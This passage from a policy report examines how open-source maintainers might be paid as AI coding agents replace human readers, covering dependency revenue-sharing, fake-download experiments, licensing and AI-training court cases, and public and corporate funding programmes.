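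This scheme fits open source better than a charge for pages, because it pays for use of the code even if the agent never opens the manual. No AI company runs such a scheme for packages, and the economists don't specify how it should treat packages installed as dependencies of other packages, a choice that determines who benefits.

Suppose an AI company has $100 to share for one application. The application imports 10 packages, which need 190 more.

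| Rule | Each of the 10 direct imports | Each of the 190 others | Total for the 190 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay direct imports only | $10 | Nothing | Nothing |
| Pay every package equally | $0.50 | $0.50 | $95 |
| Pass half down | $5 | About $0.26 | $50 |

Paying only the packages a developer imports directly would help a framework such as Tailwind CSS but leave out the compression library, as documentation income always has. An equal split would give almost all the money to packages the developer has never heard of. Passing half down looks like a compromise, but 26 cents seems a small reward for keeping the application running.

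But a deeply embedded package can appear in far more applications than a framework. Suppose 20,000 applications like this one import the framework directly, and 500,000 depend on the compression library indirectly.

| Rule | Framework | Compression library |
|---|---|---|
| Pay direct imports only | $200,000 | Nothing |
| Pay every package equally | $10,000 | $250,000 |
| Pass half down | $100,000 | About $130,000 |

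The equal split would fund infrastructure generously but do little to replace the income frameworks have lost. Passing half down helps both in this example, but how much a library receives depends on how many layers down it is. Suppose the 190 packages form two layers, with 40 just below the direct imports and 150 below those, and every layer except the lowest keeps half of what reaches it. The 40 would receive about 63 cents each and the 150 about 17 cents. With more layers, the packages at the bottom would receive even less.

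Under all three rules, packages in the same layer also earn the same amount. An encryption library that needs constant expert attention would earn no more than a ten-line routine that has not needed changes for years. A scheme could give more to packages that need more work, but somebody would have to judge how much work each package needs, and the scheme would begin to resemble a grant programme.

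If coding subscriptions brought in $10 billion a year and AI companies shared 5% of it, maintainers would receive $500 million, roughly 36 times what GitHub Sponsors has averaged. An individual project would still need wide use to earn much. To recover the $70,000 a year it lost, the template seller in the earlier example would need 14,000 applications to import its software directly, at $5 each.

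### Buying popularity

Paying for use gives people a reason to fake usage. In *Social Proof is in the Pudding*, Shen and Sood (2026) tested how easy it is to inflate two common measures of popularity and whether inflating them attracts real users.

The researchers randomly picked 100 of 622 new Python packages that had public GitHub repositories. Acquaintances starred all 100, and 25 of those packages also received 50 stars each that the researchers bought from an online shop. By the end, the typical package starred only by acquaintances had 19 more stars than the untreated packages, and the typical package with bought stars had 69 more. Neither group had a detectable increase in downloads over the following five months, and the extra stars did not lead to more forks, issues or pull requests.

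In the second experiment, a script downloaded each of 4,814 randomly chosen packages 100 times, in a way that the official statistics counted as human downloads. Later downloads didn't rise in response either. The researchers kept both manipulations small for ethical reasons, so the results don't rule out an effect from a larger campaign. The second experiment could reliably detect an increase in average downloads only if it was about 83% or more.

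The findings are reassuring about developers, who apparently look beyond a modest number of stars, but much less reassuring about payment for use. Fake downloads meant to attract users fail if no real users follow, but a scheme that pays per download would pay for them anyway. The script made about 480,000 downloads in six days, which would earn $480 at a tenth of a cent each, and a cheat could run it all year.

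Agents might also be easier to fool than people. In the published version of the study, Shen, Sood and Weitzel (2026) warn that the threat may grow where agents choose packages with little human scrutiny. The experiments took place in 2023, and nobody in them was using such an agent.

Popularity is already worth something to maintainers. Willison (2026) reports in *Codex for Open Source* that in February 2026 Anthropic offered six free months of its $200-a-month Claude Max subscription, worth $1,200 in total, to maintainers of projects with at least 5,000 stars or a million npm downloads.

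The cryptocurrency project tea shows how badly this can go. It planned to reward open-source packages with tokens according to their place in the network of dependencies. In November 2025, Amazon's security researchers reported finding more than 150,000 npm packages linked to attempts to farm those tokens. Many had no useful function and listed one another as dependencies to look important. The scheme left the registry with many junk packages to clear up before it had become a dependable source of income for maintainers.

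### Splitting packages and auditing the count

Maintainers could raise their income without faking anything, by splitting their packages. Suppose the maintainer of one of the ten direct imports splits it into ten smaller packages, and the application now imports all ten. If the scheme pays only for direct imports, the maintainer now has 10 of the 19 and receives about $53 instead of $10. Under an equal split among all packages, the maintainer's share rises from $0.50 to $4.78. If half the money passes down to indirect dependencies, it rises from $5 to about $26. The application does what it did before, but someone has to keep nine more packages secure.

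Paying each project once, however many packages it publishes, would remove most of that gain. A cheat could then register several projects, so the scheme would need to check who controls them. Paying by the amount of code would be worse, because an agent can write unnecessary code at almost no cost.

Fake use is easier to limit. Suppose a subscription costs $20 a month and the AI company shares $2 of it. If the company pools all the shared money and divides it by use, a cheat can pay $20, have an agent build thousands of applications with the cheat's own package, and take far more than $2 from other people's subscriptions. If each subscriber's $2 goes only to packages that subscriber used, the cheat can get back at most $2 for each $20 spent. The company should also count applications rather than installations, because otherwise a team whose server installs a library 80 times a day would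 look like 80 users.

These checks require data that some customers won't want to share. Koren and colleagues think the counts would intrude very little on privacy, and a monthly total for each package reveals almost nothing about any one customer. But an auditor who suspects the totals are wrong has to look at the records behind them. Those records can show which packages a company uses, which can suggest what it is building and which known faults its software contains. An auditor could inspect a random sample under a confidentiality agreement, as financial auditors do, but the AI company would first have to persuade its business customers.

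### Earlier schemes

Companies were experimenting with paying for dependencies before coding agents existed. Tidelift paid maintainers only for packages its customers used and for work the maintainers had agreed to do, which reduced the incentive to create fake packages. Another service, thanks.dev, scans a company's dependency tree and divides the company's donation among the projects it finds, including some the company never chose directly.

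Both have shown that software can trace a project's dependencies and distribute money to them. Neither seems to have published how much a typical maintainer received, or whether the payments led to faster repairs. Tidelift's 2024 survey gives an idea of how little money was reaching maintainers from all sources. Sixty percent were unpaid, and only 26% of those who were paid earned more than $1,000 a year from the work, according to a comment quoted by Slashdot. So about one maintainer in ten earned more than $1,000.

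These services depended on businesses that had decided to pay. A share of AI subscription revenue would also reach packages used by people who have never heard of a dependency, such as the hair salon owner with the booking website, but the AI companies would have to agree to pay it.

### Why an AI company might not pay first

An AI company that pays maintainers also helps its competitors, whose agents can use the same packages for free. Suppose five companies share the market, and each dollar spent on maintenance gives them better software worth $3 in total, divided equally. A company that alone pays a dollar gets back 60 cents. If all five pay a dollar, each gets back $3. Every company would be better off if all five paid than if none did, but each would do best by paying nothing while the other four paid.

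Publishers can, at least in principle, put pressure on AI companies by withholding articles, but a maintainer whose licence lets anyone use the code can't withhold it from a company that doesn't pay. When an agent runs on a freely downloadable model, there may also be no subscription revenue to share with maintainers.

AI companies pay for what they can't simply copy. Southern (2026) reports in *Cloudflare CEO Likens AI Agent Optimization To A New Version Of SEO* that, according to Cloudflare's chief executive, OpenAI pays for hints that tell its crawler when pages have changed. The maintainers of a large framework might be able to sell something similar, such as early help with changes that would break the code agents write. Few AI companies would pay for such help from the maintainers of a library that their agents never select directly.

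Koren and colleagues believe a revenue-sharing scheme needs coordination between AI companies rather than new technology. Whitacre agrees but has found coordination to be the hard part. A couple of years earlier, Whitacre had made a similar proposal, that large cloud providers add a charge for open source to their invoices, and discussed it with a couple of companies that might have adopted it. Whitacre gives no indication that either did. Whitacre also quotes the programmer Mitchell Hashimoto, who doubts that payment will ever reach a level people accept as enough "unless it is forced, taxed."

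## Could licences make AI companies pay or give credit?

Open-source licences set conditions for using code, but they never require payment, and most require credit only when someone passes on a copy. If AI companies will pay only when forced to, a project could switch to a licence that requires more, but it would then no longer be open source.

### What common licences require

Permissive licences, such as MIT and Apache 2.0, let anyone reuse the code, even in a closed product, as long as the author's copyright notice and the licence text stay with each copy. The best-known copyleft licence, the GNU General Public License (GPL), also requires anyone who distributes a program derived from the code to release that program under the GPL and provide its source code. The LGPL, a weaker version for libraries, lets closed programs call the library but keeps changes to the library itself open. The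 AGPL, a stronger version, also covers companies that run a modified copy as an online service.

| What an AI system does | Code under MIT or Apache | Code under the GPL | Documentation under CC BY |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installs the package or reads the page | Nothing beyond leaving the notices in place | The same | Nothing |
| Explains it in different words | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Reproduces a substantial part for others | Include the notices | Include the notices and keep derived programs under the GPL | Credit the author |
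| Trains a model on it | Unsettled | Unsettled | Unsettled |

When a coding agent installs a package, the registry normally delivers the licence file with the code. The salon owner's booking website can therefore use an MIT date library for years without breaking any terms or paying anyone. The same is true of a GPL library that runs only on the salon's server, because the GPL's conditions apply when someone distributes the program. If the website sends a library's code to visitors' browsers, the licence conditions apply, but they don't include a fee.

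Courts enforce these conditions against ordinary copying. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) cites a case in which the Paris Court of Appeal ordered the telecoms company Orange to pay damages for breaching the GPL.

Documentation often has a separate licence. Kubernetes, a system for running software across many servers, uses Apache 2.0 for its code and CC BY 4.0 for its documentation. CC BY, a Creative Commons licence, requires credit when someone shares the text or an adaptation of it. But copyright protects a manual's wording, not the facts in it. An assistant that copied three paragraphs into an answer would normally have to credit the authors, but one that explained in its own words that Tailwind's "leading" classes set line height would only be stating a fact.

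A project could also ban AI agents in its website's terms of use. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) reports that, in a dispute between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity, a federal appeals court held that the user, not Perplexity, had "accessed" Amazon's computers. The ruling makes anti-hacking law a weak tool against agents that act for users, but the court left open claims for breach of a site's terms. Even a successful claim would do little for a project if it publishes the same pages in an openly licensed repository.

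### Does training need permission?

In the United States, the answer depends on fair use, which allows some copying without permission. Judges weigh the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, the amount copied and the effect on its market. A use is more likely to be fair if it is "transformative", meaning it serves a new purpose instead of replacing the original.

In June 2025, two California judges ruled on whether AI training was fair use, both in cases about books. In Bartz v. Anthropic, Judge William Alsup found that training was fair use but that building a library of pirated books was not, as Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025) reports. In Kadrey v. Meta, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta. PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026) explains that Chhabria considered the training highly transformative, so the thirteen authors needed to win decisively on market harm, but the record contained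 no evidence of it. Better evidence could therefore change the result in another case.

Thomson Reuters won a copyright case against Ross Intelligence, which had used thousands of Thomson Reuters' summaries of legal points to train a competing search engine. On 29 September 2026, the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court in Philadelphia, rejected Ross's fair-use defence. This was the first appeals ruling on AI training, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026). Unlike a coding assistant, however, Ross's product did not generate new content.

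A larger case is pending in New York, where authors and news publishers are suing OpenAI and Microsoft. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that the parties asked Judge Sidney Stein in September to decide the fair-use question without a trial, and that he has accepted 56 briefs from outsiders. The US government is among those backing fair use, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026). The Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents copyright owners, argues that a market for training licences already exists, so unlicensed training does measurable harm.

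That argument is harder to make for open-source code. A publisher can point to a fee that an AI company should have paid, but a maintainer who chose the MIT licence has already let everyone copy the code for free. Tailwind Labs' paid components would be closer to the Ross case, because a model trained on them could produce competing components. Tailwind Labs would have to show that the model learned from the paid components rather than free ones such as shadcn/ui.

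Even if courts decided that training needs permission, open-source licences already permit copying on certain conditions. An AI company might try to meet the MIT licence's condition by publishing the notices of every project in its training data. The MIT licence is about a kilobyte long, so a million notices would fill roughly a gigabyte. Hardly anyone would read them, so the maintainers would gain little recognition.

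Copyleft could have a bigger effect. If a model counted as a work derived from GPL code, its developer might have to release the model under the GPL. But *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) describes the application of software licences to AI models as unsettled. According to *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026), a basic difficulty is that a model's numerical parameters are not source code, and people disagree about whether a standard open-source licence can govern them.

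Some AI developers follow licences cautiously without waiting for the courts. *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (2026) describes how the builders of a Dutch language model used only code with the four most common open-source licences whose terms they could most easily apply to training. They also left out texts whose licences forbid adaptations. Following licences in this way respects authors' wishes but doesn't pay them.

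### The European opt-out

European Union law gives copyright owners a clearer way to refuse text and data mining, the automated analysis of works for patterns. Article 4 of the 2019 Copyright Directive lets anyone who has lawful access to a work copy it for this purpose, unless the owner has reserved that right. For material published online, the reservation should be machine-readable. Under Article 3, however, research organisations may mine works for scientific research even if the owner objects.

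The EU's AI Act requires companies that supply general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting these opt-outs. A publisher that opts out can offer a licence for a fee. The opt-out is less useful to an open-source project, because an AI company may not need the mining exception if the project's licence already lets it copy the code. The company would still have to meet the licence's conditions, but it is unclear how they apply to a model.

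A documentation site can state its opt-out in robots.txt, but a copy of the manual on another site may carry no such notice. Many model developers rely on Common Crawl, an organisation that collects and redistributes web pages. *GPT-NL Public Corpus* says it is unclear whether training on Common Crawl's data complies with EU law.

### Must an AI tool keep the author's name?

A model's output can infringe copyright if it reproduces enough protected code, whether or not the training was lawful. Short pieces of code are often hard to protect because copyright doesn't cover wording when there are only a few ways to express an idea, a rule called the merger doctrine. For example, a line that opens a file looks much the same whoever writes it. The Ross decision may affect how far copyright protection reaches. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that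 the court misapplied the merger doctrine when it held that the legal summaries in that case were protectable.

The main case about code concerns missing names and notices. In 2022, several anonymous programmers sued GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI over the coding tools Copilot and Codex. Their complaint includes examples of Copilot reproducing their code "essentially verbatim" without the notices their licences required.

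The programmers relied on section 1202(b) of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids removing or altering information such as an author's name or licence terms. The law allows damages of $2,500 to $25,000 per violation, so 1,000 violations would cost at least $2.5 million. A win could have given AI companies a strong reason to track where code came from.

On 16 September 2026, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, rejected the claim. Judge Miller (2026), in *Doe v. GitHub, Inc.*, wrote that the tools create new works that never contained the information, so they don't "remove or alter" it. Someone who copies a file and deletes the author's name may break the law, but on this reading a model that writes a similar function without the name has not removed anything.

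The ruling does not give AI companies complete protection. The court refused to consider a separate theory about the code that went into the models, because the programmers had forfeited it. CCIA, a technology industry group that had supported GitHub in the case, notes in *Doe v. Github* (2026) that similarity can still be circumstantial evidence that someone removed a notice. The appeal also did not cover two claims for breach of contract. In one, the programmers accuse all the defendants of violating open-source licences, and in the other, they accuse GitHub of selling licensed material.

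A day after the decision, Anthropic cited it in its defence against music publishers who accuse the company of removing copyright information, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic tells Judge Lee the Ninth Circuit's Doe v. GitHub ruling supports* (2026). The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, welcomed the ruling. *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim* (Mullin, 2026) describes the programmers' claim as an attempt to turn a narrow rule into a new source of liability.

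### Charging AI users

A maintainer could write a licence that charges companies whenever their AI agents use a package, but the project would then be source-available rather than open source. The Open Source Definition forbids both royalties and discrimination against any field of use.

A new licence would also apply only to new releases. Open-source licences are meant to be perpetual and irrevocable. GitHub, Mozilla and two AI companies defended this principle when they asked California to amend a bill with conflicting rules on revoking licences. An agent could keep using the last open release, and other developers could maintain it.

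Companies have had mixed results with source-available licences. Elastic, which makes search software, and Redis, which makes a fast database, restricted their licences when cloud providers began selling hosted versions of their products. Rivals continued the open versions as OpenSearch and Valkey. Both companies later brought back an open-source option, the AGPL, as Bleasel recounts. The AGPL lets a cloud provider sell a hosted version but requires it to share its changes.

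Delayed-release licences are a compromise between proprietary and open-source licensing. Under the Business Source License, each version becomes open source after a set period of up to four years. HashiCorp, which makes tools for managing servers, adopted it in 2023, and other companies responded by backing an open copy of its best-known product, Terraform. The Functional Source License, created by the software company Sentry, bans competing products for two years, then makes the code available under the MIT or Apache licence.

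These licences target competitors who sell the same software, so they rarely affect an assistant that answers questions about it or an agent that installs it for an ordinary customer. They can protect a hosting business for a while, since a two-year-old version lacks recent improvements and security fixes. They would have done little to help a template seller that lost its readers.

tldraw, a company that makes a toolkit for building drawing apps, charges more directly. Developers can try the toolkit freely, but they need a licence key to use it in a finished product, and it doesn't matter whether a person or an agent chose it. Assistants can misrepresent the terms, however. When tldraw (2026) checked what six AI models said about its product, the mistakes included a "$20,000 annual revenue threshold" that had never been in any of its licences. A small company that trusted such an answer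 might wrongly think it didn't have to pay.

Most licences that deal specifically with AI govern models. Meta's Llama licences, for instance, restrict how people may use and redistribute its models. For ordinary software, a volunteer project called Non-AI Licenses offers versions of MIT and other familiar licences that ban AI training, but no major package seems to have adopted one. Such a ban may also be ineffective in the United States, because a company that can rely on fair use doesn't need the licence's permission to train on the code.

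### Rebuilding software from its tests

A licence protects even less if an agent can reproduce what the software does without copying its code. Many projects publish a test suite, a large set of checks that specify what the program should do in particular situations. An agent can write new code, run the tests, fix the failures and repeat until nearly everything passes. In *tldraw issue*, Willison (2026) considers a comprehensive suite enough to rebuild any open-source library from scratch, possibly in another programming language.

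In October 2026, AI agents working for the developer Theo Browne translated the compiler for TypeScript, a popular programming language, from Go to Rust. According to Bleasel, the Rust version passed nearly all of the compiler's official tests. Microsoft's compiler is open source, so the translation didn't avoid a payment, but the same method could work on software with a stricter licence.

tldraw raised this possibility in February 2026, when it proposed moving its tests to a private repository. Cloudflare had just built vinext, its AI-made version of Next.js, in about a week. tldraw already had a licence that required payment for commercial use, but a company with an independent rebuild might not need that licence.

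The tests stayed public, and Steve Ruiz of tldraw later said the proposal to move them was mostly a joke. tldraw had also posted a proposal to translate its source code into Traditional Chinese. A maintainer argued against moving the tests because separating them from the code would slow development and because tldraw's value lay in making good product decisions, according to Rosa Del Mar (2026). Hiding the tests would also have made it harder for honest contributors to check their changes.

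A rebuild that passes the tests can still be worse than the original. In the first week after Cloudflare released vinext, Vercel reported seven security flaws in it and the security firm Hacktron found 24, though the two sets may overlap. One flaw leaked users' login sessions between requests. Tests cover only the problems someone thought to check for, so a buyer may prefer to pay people who know what the tests miss.

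### The chardet dispute

An AI rewrite of a Python library has already caused a licensing dispute. The library, chardet, works out which character encoding a text uses so that programs can display it correctly. Mark Pilgrim released it in 2006 under the LGPL, and Dan Blanchard has published every version since July 2012. Corbet (2026) reports in *The relicensing of chardet* that in early March 2026 Blanchard replaced the code with a version written using Claude and switched to the MIT licence.

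The new version kept the same name and worked as a direct replacement, so existing users could receive it as a routine update. *Chardet Relicensing Dispute Exposes How AI Rewrites Threaten Open Source* reports that the library is downloaded 130 million times a month and that the rewrite took five days. Pilgrim objected to the licence change and disputed Blanchard's description of the work as a clean-room rewrite.

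In a traditional clean-room rewrite, one team studies the original program and describes what it does. A second team, which has never seen the original code, writes a new program from that description. Blanchard had maintained the old code for more than a decade, and Claude may have been trained on it, so neither clearly qualified for the second team.

But a clean room is only a way to prove that nobody copied protected code, and a rewrite done without one can be lawful if it contains none of the original's protected expression. In Blanchard's analysis, the new version had less than 1.3% structural similarity to earlier versions. In a comment quoted by Willison (2026), Richard Fontana, a lawyer who helped write version 3 of the LGPL, saw no basis for requiring the new version to keep that licence. He noted that nobody, including Pilgrim, had identified protected material that survived from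 the earlier versions. No court has ruled on the dispute.

Blanchard's new licence may be hard to enforce. Copyright requires a human author, so code produced entirely by AI is unlikely to qualify, according to *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026). Code might get some protection if a person directed or edited the work. Companies that use coding agents are responding by recording their engineers' contributions and relying more on trade secrets, according to Law360's *'Vibe Coding' Pushes Cos. To Rethink Copyright Protection*. Open-source projects can't treat their published code as a trade secret, and their licences may cover less of it as agents write more.

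### Should the terms be stricter?

Supporters of stricter terms see an open-source licence as a bargain in which authors give up payment but expect credit or, under copyleft, access to other people's improvements. If a model can learn from the code and produce an equivalent without meeting either condition, AI companies benefit and the authors get nothing in return. This complaint is strongest for authors who chose copyleft, because they deliberately asked for more than credit.

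Opponents worry that restrictions would make software much harder to combine. If 1% of all packages had a special licence for AI use, and those packages were spread at random, an application with 200 packages would have a 0.99^200, or about 13%, chance of avoiding them all. About 87% of such applications would therefore contain at least one package whose terms somebody had to check. Many companies would tell their agents to choose other packages.

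Restrictions on AI use could also stop people who can't code from changing their software. Bleasel traces free software back to 1980, when the programmer Richard Stallman couldn't adapt a new Xerox printer as he had the old one because he couldn't get its source code. For decades, the right to change a program mattered mainly to people who could code. Now an ordinary user can ask an AI agent to do it, unless the licence bans AI use.

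A company with a popular product and paying customers can sometimes set stricter terms, as tldraw has with its licence keys. The maintainer of a compression library has much less bargaining power, because developers whose packages depend on it could stay on the last free version, switch to a rival or have an AI agent write a replacement.

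## Can companies, foundations and governments replace the lost income?

A project that has lost customers or advertisers may need money that doesn't depend on its readers, such as grants, salaries and donations. Governments have mostly designed their funding programmes for deeply embedded infrastructure, so a company like Tailwind Labs might not have qualified.

### Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency

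In 2022, the German government began paying for work on low-level libraries, tools and protocols through its Sovereign Tech Fund. Two years later, the fund had put more than €23.5 million into over 60 technologies and become part of a new Sovereign Tech Agency (Groh and Krakenbürger, *The Sovereign Tech Fund*). That is an average of a little under €400,000 per technology, enough to employ a few engineers for a year.

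The fund looks for widely used software that needs attention, and signs contracts for specific work on it. This suits a project with a defined task better than one that needs somebody to answer security reports every week, so the agency also runs a fellowship that pays maintainers themselves. Its audit of PHP showed that paying people to find faults doesn't ensure that anyone repairs them quickly.

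Many more projects apply than the fund can support. heise's *More than funding* reported in late 2024 that the fund had received 500 applications for a total of €114 million, nearly five times what it had provided. The government planned to raise the budget to €29 million, about a quarter of the amount requested.

### A European fund

Germany pays for software that the whole world uses, so other countries benefit without contributing. Tech.eu's *Chronic underfunding of open source software poses strategic risk* (2025) describes a proposal to share the cost through an EU Sovereign Tech Fund of at least €350 million over seven years. That minimum works out to €50 million a year, about four times the size of the German fund in its first two years.

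The fund could be a central EU institution, or a group of member states could provide the first money and apply for more from the EU budget, which Tech.eu calls the "pragmatic model". The group could start without waiting for every country, but the fund would depend on the few that joined.

GitHub commissioned the study behind the proposal and helped to pay for it. OpenForum Europe, a think tank in Brussels, wrote it with two research institutes. GitHub also argues for the fund in *We need a European Sovereign Tech Fund*. GitHub's owner, Microsoft, uses a great deal of open-source software and would benefit if taxpayers paid to maintain more of it. But the fund has much wider support. Open Future's *Public letter calls for EU investment in open source sustainability* (2025) describes a letter from dozens of companies and civil-society groups, and OpenForum Europe's *Public Letter* (2026)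 repeated the request to the president of the European Commission in May.

The European Commission responded in June 2026 with a plan for an Open Source Maintenance Instrument. Its *Open source strategy* lists the instrument alongside a map of critical dependencies and backup copies of important software. The Open Source Initiative thinks the instrument and the European Competitiveness Fund, a proposed part of the EU's next budget, could together fill the gap. In September 2025, an opinion piece in The Next Web had complained that the fund did not make open source a priority.

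The Commission estimates that its whole open-source strategy will need about €2 billion over seven years. It says only that governments and companies will need to find the money, although Buytaert (2026) calls the sum a pledge in *Europe turns to Open Source for independence*. Buytaert also points out that €2 billion is about three days' worth of the €264 billion that Europe spends each year, mostly on American software and services. Solutions Magazine's *For the first time, open-source software is seen as a lever* reports that the Centres for European Policy Network, a group of think tanks, wants more.

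Maintaining existing libraries costs far less than replacing American software, so comparing the budget with €264 billion makes sense only if the goal is replacement. Spread evenly over seven years, €2 billion is about €286 million a year, which would pay for one engineer at each of 2,860 components if an engineer costs €100,000 a year. However, the strategy also covers start-ups, training and new software, and it sets no separate sum for maintenance. Some of the €2 billion may also continue existing programmes, since the EU has already allocated €800 million to open source in its current seven-year budget.

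The Commission's main aim is to make Europe less dependent on foreign technology, which may affect who gets the money. It wants the instrument to pay for upkeep and to give Europe the ability to fork projects, or continue them as separate versions. A European fork of a library would protect its European users if the original became unavailable, but it would not necessarily help the person who maintains the original.

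AI-driven attacks have given officials another reason to act. *European Union hit by 'AI-generated' cyber attack* (Cameron, 2026) reports that the Commission detected a campaign against its own systems on 22 October, the day after the emergency PHP release. The Commission's spokesman mentioned temporary shutdowns and an investigation but no new funding for maintainers. The June strategy isn't a law, and the Free Software Foundation Europe (FSFE), which campaigns for publicly funded software to be open source, argues in *EU Tech Sovereignty* (2026) that the strategy's success depends on binding rules and long-term funding.

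### An American grant and its conditions

In the United States, the National Science Foundation offers two-year grants for the security of open-source software. The Python Software Foundation, which runs PyPI, won approval for one worth $1.5 million but withdrew its proposal in October 2025. The terms restricted diversity, equity and inclusion programmes across the whole foundation, not just in the funded work. The government could also have reclaimed money already spent, which was a serious risk for an organisation with a budget of about $5 million a year.

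In January 2026, Anthropic gave the Python Software Foundation $1.5 million over two years, mainly for security work. This replaced a public grant of the same size, for similar work, that the foundation had turned down less than three months earlier. But Python is one of the world's best-known languages, and AI companies depend on it heavily. A small library that turned down a grant would be unlikely to get such a replacement.

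### Security programmes that companies pay for

Alpha-Omega, a Linux Foundation project that Microsoft and Google started funding in 2022, pays for security work at important open-source organisations. One of its grants funds the PHP Foundation's Ecosystem Security Team. In September 2026, the team temporarily took on another developer (Barron, 2026, *Welcoming Daniel Scherzer to the Ecosystem Security Team*). The developer's job was to deal with reports, many of them AI-assisted, of weaknesses that were not real vulnerabilities but that PHP would be sturdier without. Fixing these weaknesses also prevents people from reporting them again.

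A grant like this pays for the work that had overwhelmed curl's maintainers, but the reports will probably keep coming after the short-term job ends.

GitHub's Secure Open Source Fund gives smaller sums to more projects. Each receives $10,000, three weeks of security training, and follow-up over the next year. The money is too little to live on, but it can pay for a few weeks of overdue work.

Companies that join the Open Source Pledge, which Sentry launched in 2024, promise to pay maintainers at least $2,000 a year for every developer they employ. A company with 50 developers would pay at least $100,000 a year. It can choose the recipients, so a well-known framework might receive all the money. If the company instead divided $100,000 equally among 1,180 components, the average number per application in Black Duck's data, each would receive about $85.

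AI companies have become important donors too. In March 2026, several AI companies and the large cloud providers gave $12.5 million to Alpha-Omega and its sister organisation, the Open Source Security Foundation. In April, Anthropic offered up to $100 million in credits for using its models to find vulnerabilities, and $4 million in cash donations to open-source security organisations.

At $45 an hour, the rate the 2024 funding report used, $4 million in donations pays for about 89,000 hours of work. That is roughly 17 hours for each of the 5,087 findings that Anthropic had reported to maintainers by November, which might be enough to fix a simple fault. But the donations went to a few large organisations, while the reports went to individual projects.

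| Source | Amount | What it pays for | Who chooses | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sovereign Tech Fund | €23.5 million in its first two years | Specific work on low-level software | The agency, mostly from applications | The length of the contract |
| Proposed EU fund | At least €350 million over seven years | Maintenance, security and improvements | Undecided | Undecided |
| US science grants | $1.5 million in Python's case | Security of widely used software | The government, from applications | Two years |
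| Alpha-Omega | A share of $12.5 million in March 2026 | Security staff and projects | Alpha-Omega | A fixed term, sometimes renewed |
| GitHub's security fund | $10,000 per project | Training and security work | GitHub, from applications | About a year |
| Open Source Pledge | $2,000 per developer per year | Whatever the maintainer needs | Each company | As long as the company keeps paying |
| Anthropic's gift to Python | $1.5 million | Mainly security | Anthropic | Two years |

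Hardly any of this money lasts as long as the software does. Solutions Magazine reports that many experts want the Commission to tie funding to maintenance throughout a project's life. This could stop developers from taking a grant, releasing something new and abandoning it, but it would be fair only if the payments continued for as long as the obligation.

### Do the grants work?

None of these funders seems to have published a study comparing the projects it supported with similar ones it did not. They mostly publish lists of completed work. GitHub, for example, reported in August 2025 that the first 71 projects in its programme had fixed more than 1,100 vulnerabilities detected by its scanning tool. At $10,000 per project, that comes to less than $650 per fix, but scanning tools flag many minor problems, and some of the projects might have fixed theirs without the funding.

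The best figures on what happens after a grant come from the EU's Next Generation Internet programme, which has spent about €190 million on more than 1,700 projects since 2018, or roughly €110,000 each. According to the European Commission's *European Tech Sovereignty, accompanied by an EU Open Source Strategy* (2026), 74% of projects "follow through" after their first grant and 32% have obtained renewed or additional funding. If both figures cover the same projects, at least 42% continued without further funding.

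That is encouraging, although "follow through" could mean anything from active development to an occasional update. About a quarter of the projects did not follow through at all. The programme also mostly funded new alternatives to existing products, so its results may not apply to a twenty-year-old library that needs someone to fix bugs. The programme's current projects end by 2027, and the Commission plans to continue the work under a new name, the Open Internet Stack.

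The Commission's plans for measuring its new strategy have similar gaps. It will record what share of the software on its list of critical dependencies receives support, which helps find neglected projects. But it doesn't plan to measure how quickly those projects fix faults or how many keep their maintainers. For the Open Internet Stack, it will count downloads, an unreliable measure of use.

Germany's Sovereign Tech Fund has the data for a better test. It could compare the projects it supported with applicants that narrowly missed out, since the two groups probably had similar needs and ambitions. If the supported projects fixed bugs faster and kept more of their maintainers three years later, that would be good evidence that the funding was the reason.

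### What the Cyber Resilience Act requires

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act could give companies a stronger reason to pay for open-source maintenance, though it provides no funding itself. It makes manufacturers responsible for the security of most hardware and software products sold in the EU, from routers to phone apps, including any open-source components inside them.

| Who | Main duties | Since or from |
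|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers | Report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting, and severe security incidents | 11 September 2026 |
| Manufacturers | Design secure products, check their components and fix faults, normally for at least five years | 11 December 2027 |
| Open-source stewards | Have a written security policy and cooperate with the authorities | 11 December 2027 |
| Volunteers who don't sell their software | None | Not applicable |

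A manufacturer must send a first warning within 24 hours of learning about an attack and a fuller report within 72 hours. For the most serious breaches of the law, authorities can fine it up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

An open-source steward is an organisation, other than a manufacturer, that gives lasting support to open-source software intended for commercial use and keeps it viable. The Python Software Foundation is a typical candidate. A steward has some reporting duties, but authorities can't fine it for breaking the rules. The European Commission was still preparing guidance on the definition in June 2026, so some organisations may not yet know whether they qualify.

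Suppose a company sells a router that contains the volunteer's compression library. From December 2027, if the company finds a fault in the library, it must tell the volunteer and fix the fault in its router. If it writes a patch, it must share the code, but the law doesn't require it to pay the volunteer. The volunteer might receive a good patch that saves a weekend's work, or reports of the same fault from 50 router companies.

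Manufacturers might pay for security attestations, however. The law allows for these voluntary attestations, which would confirm that an open-source component meets certain requirements. A manufacturer could use one instead of doing all the checks itself. OSI wants stewards to be able to earn money from attestations, but notes that the Commission's promise to speed them up doesn't explicitly mention funding.

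Attestations could be hard to charge for, like the software itself. If 1,000 manufacturers each paid €100 for one, a library would earn €100,000. But if the first buyer could publish the document, the other 999 would not need to pay. A steward might earn more by selling something that customers can't share, such as a guaranteed response within a day.

The law could also help public funders find neglected software. Manufacturers will have to keep a software bill of materials, which lists the components in a product. The Commission wants to use these lists to identify the dependencies Europe relies on most. But the lists only have to cover a product's top-level dependencies, so a compression library several layers down may not appear.

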